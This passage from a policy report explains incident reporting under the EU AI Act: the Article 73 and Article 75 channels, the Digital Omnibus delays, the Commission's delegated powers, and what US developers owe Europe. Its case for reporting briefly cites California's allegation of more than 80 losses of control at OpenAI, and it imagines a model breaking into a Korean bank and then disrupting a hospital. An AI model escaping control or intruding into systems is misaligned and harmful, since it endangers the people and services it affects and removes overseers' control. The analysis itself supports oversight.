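Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, they go to the AI Office if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office about a high-risk hiring tool built on its own model. Critical infrastructure is an exception, so OpenAI would report to the national authority if it sold software for controlling a water supply.

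The deadlines are not yet important in practice because of a law that the EU passed in 2026.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply to systems in listed uses such as hiring from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards were late and national governments were slow to prepare.

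The Omnibus did not change the start date of Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Steptoe points out that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The most sensible reading is that nobody has to file an Article 73 report until those rules apply, although the Omnibus has no express provision on this.

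Some providers may never have to report, because the Act will cover a system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the reporting duty for years by making no significant changes to its design. A separate rule applies to systems that public authorities use.

The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms that they have applied since August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring earlier models into compliance. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office fine providers of the systems it supervises for breaking any applicable part of the Act, including the incident duty, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company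 that defies an information order.

### Who can change the European duties

The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold by adopting a delegated act, a type of regulation for changing less essential parts of an EU law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period. Either can also take the power away from the Commission.

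Letting the Commission adjust the threshold is a good compromise between the 2025 bill in Congress, which left every change to legislators, and the FRONTIER Act, which allows only increases. A Commission that disliked the reporting duty could still try to set the threshold so high that no model reached it. That would probably be unlawful, because it would cancel an essential part of the Act and because the Commission is supposed to adjust the threshold as technology changes.

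The Commission could not postpone the high-risk rules without approval from Parliament and the Council. It proposed the AI Omnibus on November 19, 2025, and the law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That process took 250 days, whereas President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in one day. Because the Omnibus took effect only six days before the original deadline for the high-risk rules, companies could not safely stop preparing.

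Statute therefore protected the European duties from a sudden change of policy but did not make them permanent. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses, and they could do the same to the model duties. The Commission can also weaken the model duties without a new law by choosing not to investigate or fine anyone.

### A dedicated AI channel or an existing one

Most governments outside the United States and China have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, searched the laws, guidance and strategies of 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, for rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of those areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

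The survey found that reporting duties mostly use channels that governments built for other purposes. For example, South Korea's Electronic Financial Transactions Act requires a bank to promptly notify the Financial Services Commission if a cyber intrusion disrupts its systems. The duty applies whether the intruder is a person or an AI model, so the government did not need a new AI law to require reports of such attacks by AI models.

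An existing channel has advantages because the regulator already has staff, forms and penalties, and knows the companies that report to it. A bank also avoids sending the same facts to two agencies during an emergency.

This law is limited because it places the reporting duty on the bank. If an American model broke into a Korean bank, the bank would have to report the intrusion, but the law would not require the developer to explain what its model had done. If the same model then disrupted a hospital, a different regulator might handle the case, and the two regulators might not realize that one model was responsible for both incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in the United States has the same problem. Existing channels work well for harm within one industry, but finding a fault in a model that many industries use requires reports from its developer.

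The EU combines AI-specific reporting with reporting under other laws. Developers report on their models to the AI Office. If a provider of a system in a listed use already has an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law, Article 73 of the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A similar limit applies to medical devices. For AI in machinery, the Omnibus requires the Commission to write the incident rules into machinery law by August 2028.

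A dedicated reporting channel can still miss a pattern of smaller incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU Act and California's SB 53 by Gomez and others, who found no mechanism for combining related incidents that individually fall below the reporting threshold. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. If none had been serious enough to report by itself, a regulator relying on incident reports might not have learned of any of them.

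### What an American developer must report in Europe

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are established. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

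An American developer that offers a frontier model in the EU must notify the Commission about the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, even if no American law requires either. It must also answer the office's formal demands for information. If it sells high-risk systems, it will have to report serious incidents involving them once the rules for those systems apply. An American president cannot waive any of these duties. The developer could avoid them by staying out of the EU, but it would lose a very large market.

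None of the three articles requires the Commission to share these reports with the United States government. But a developer that has investigated an incident for the AI Office could send much the same account to an American agency with little extra work. This weakens the argument that a federal incident-reporting law would impose a heavy new burden on companies already serving Europe.

European enforcement is also uncertain. Schwab and colleagues report that the policy analyst Anton Leicht considers enforcement of the Act against frontier developers politically fragile. The American government could threaten trade measures if the Commission fined an American company, and the Commission might then settle for a promise to do better. A company would be unwise to rely on that, since the Commission could still fine it hundreds of millions of euros.

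American secrecy rules could create a more difficult conflict. A developer that learned of a dangerous flaw through the classified cyber tests in President Trump's June 2026 order could not lawfully send those results to EU authorities. If the flaw later caused a serious incident in Europe, the developer would still have to report what it knew from unclassified sources. The developer would be safer if it had also run its own tests.
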